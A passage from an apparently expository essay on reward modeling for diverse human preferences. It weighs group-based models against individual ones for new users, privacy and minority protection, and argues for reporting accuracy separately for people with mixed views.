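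More varied answers could also reintroduce the assumption that preferences come in bundles. A model meant to represent diverse values may write one thoroughly progressive answer and one thoroughly conservative one. A rater who agrees with half of each still has to choose one, and the reward model will then learn that people want bundles. Developers could avoid this by including answers that mix positions, though none of these studies tested that.

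### When groups are worth the loss

The best argument for groups and shared features is that most people provide very little data. When Eldagla and colleagues learned personal weights for new users from five comparisons each, predictions were about 1.2 points worse than when everyone was treated alike. With more comparisons, personal weights did no worse, but also no better. Pooled data is therefore the better guide for new users. Barreto and colleagues found that adapting to individuals helps more when there are more raters and they disagree more, so a developer can reasonably limit it to subjects on which people differ.

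Sorensen and colleagues note that grouping also has a privacy advantage, since placing someone in one of eight groups reveals less than a written profile of their values. But group membership can still be sensitive if everyone in the group votes the same way. Participants in PRISM-X seemed to care more about how a system learned their preferences. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods that use what people deliberately tell the system or how they rate its answers at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics and chat history.

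Modeling people in groups can also protect minorities. A shared reward model mostly follows the majority, and it can look accurate while missing everyone else's views. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three different answers. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the group, but it predicts that nobody holds the least common opinion. Giving each group its own model and a guaranteed weight in the result would make this error harder to overlook. But how to set the weights is a political choice. If every group counts equally, splitting one group in two doubles its weight relative to every other group, even though nobody has changed their mind.

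This protects a minority's typical opinion, which may not help a member who disagrees with it. The gun owner who wants public insurance could be outvoted on guns in the whole population's model and on insurance in the conservative model. Adding more groups would help only if one of them combined these two opinions. Ten yes-or-no issues already allow 1,024 combinations of opinions, and with many issues there are far more than any list of groups could cover.

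A system can use both pooled data and personal opinions if it keeps them separate. Shared features can handle style and provide a cautious first guess about politics, while anything the user says about insurance changes only the personal term for insurance. Developers would then need to check that this term works, and they can't do that from average accuracy alone. In the made-up group, assuming full bundles is 70% accurate overall but wrong about everyone with a mixed combination of views. Reporting results for those people separately would reveal these errors.
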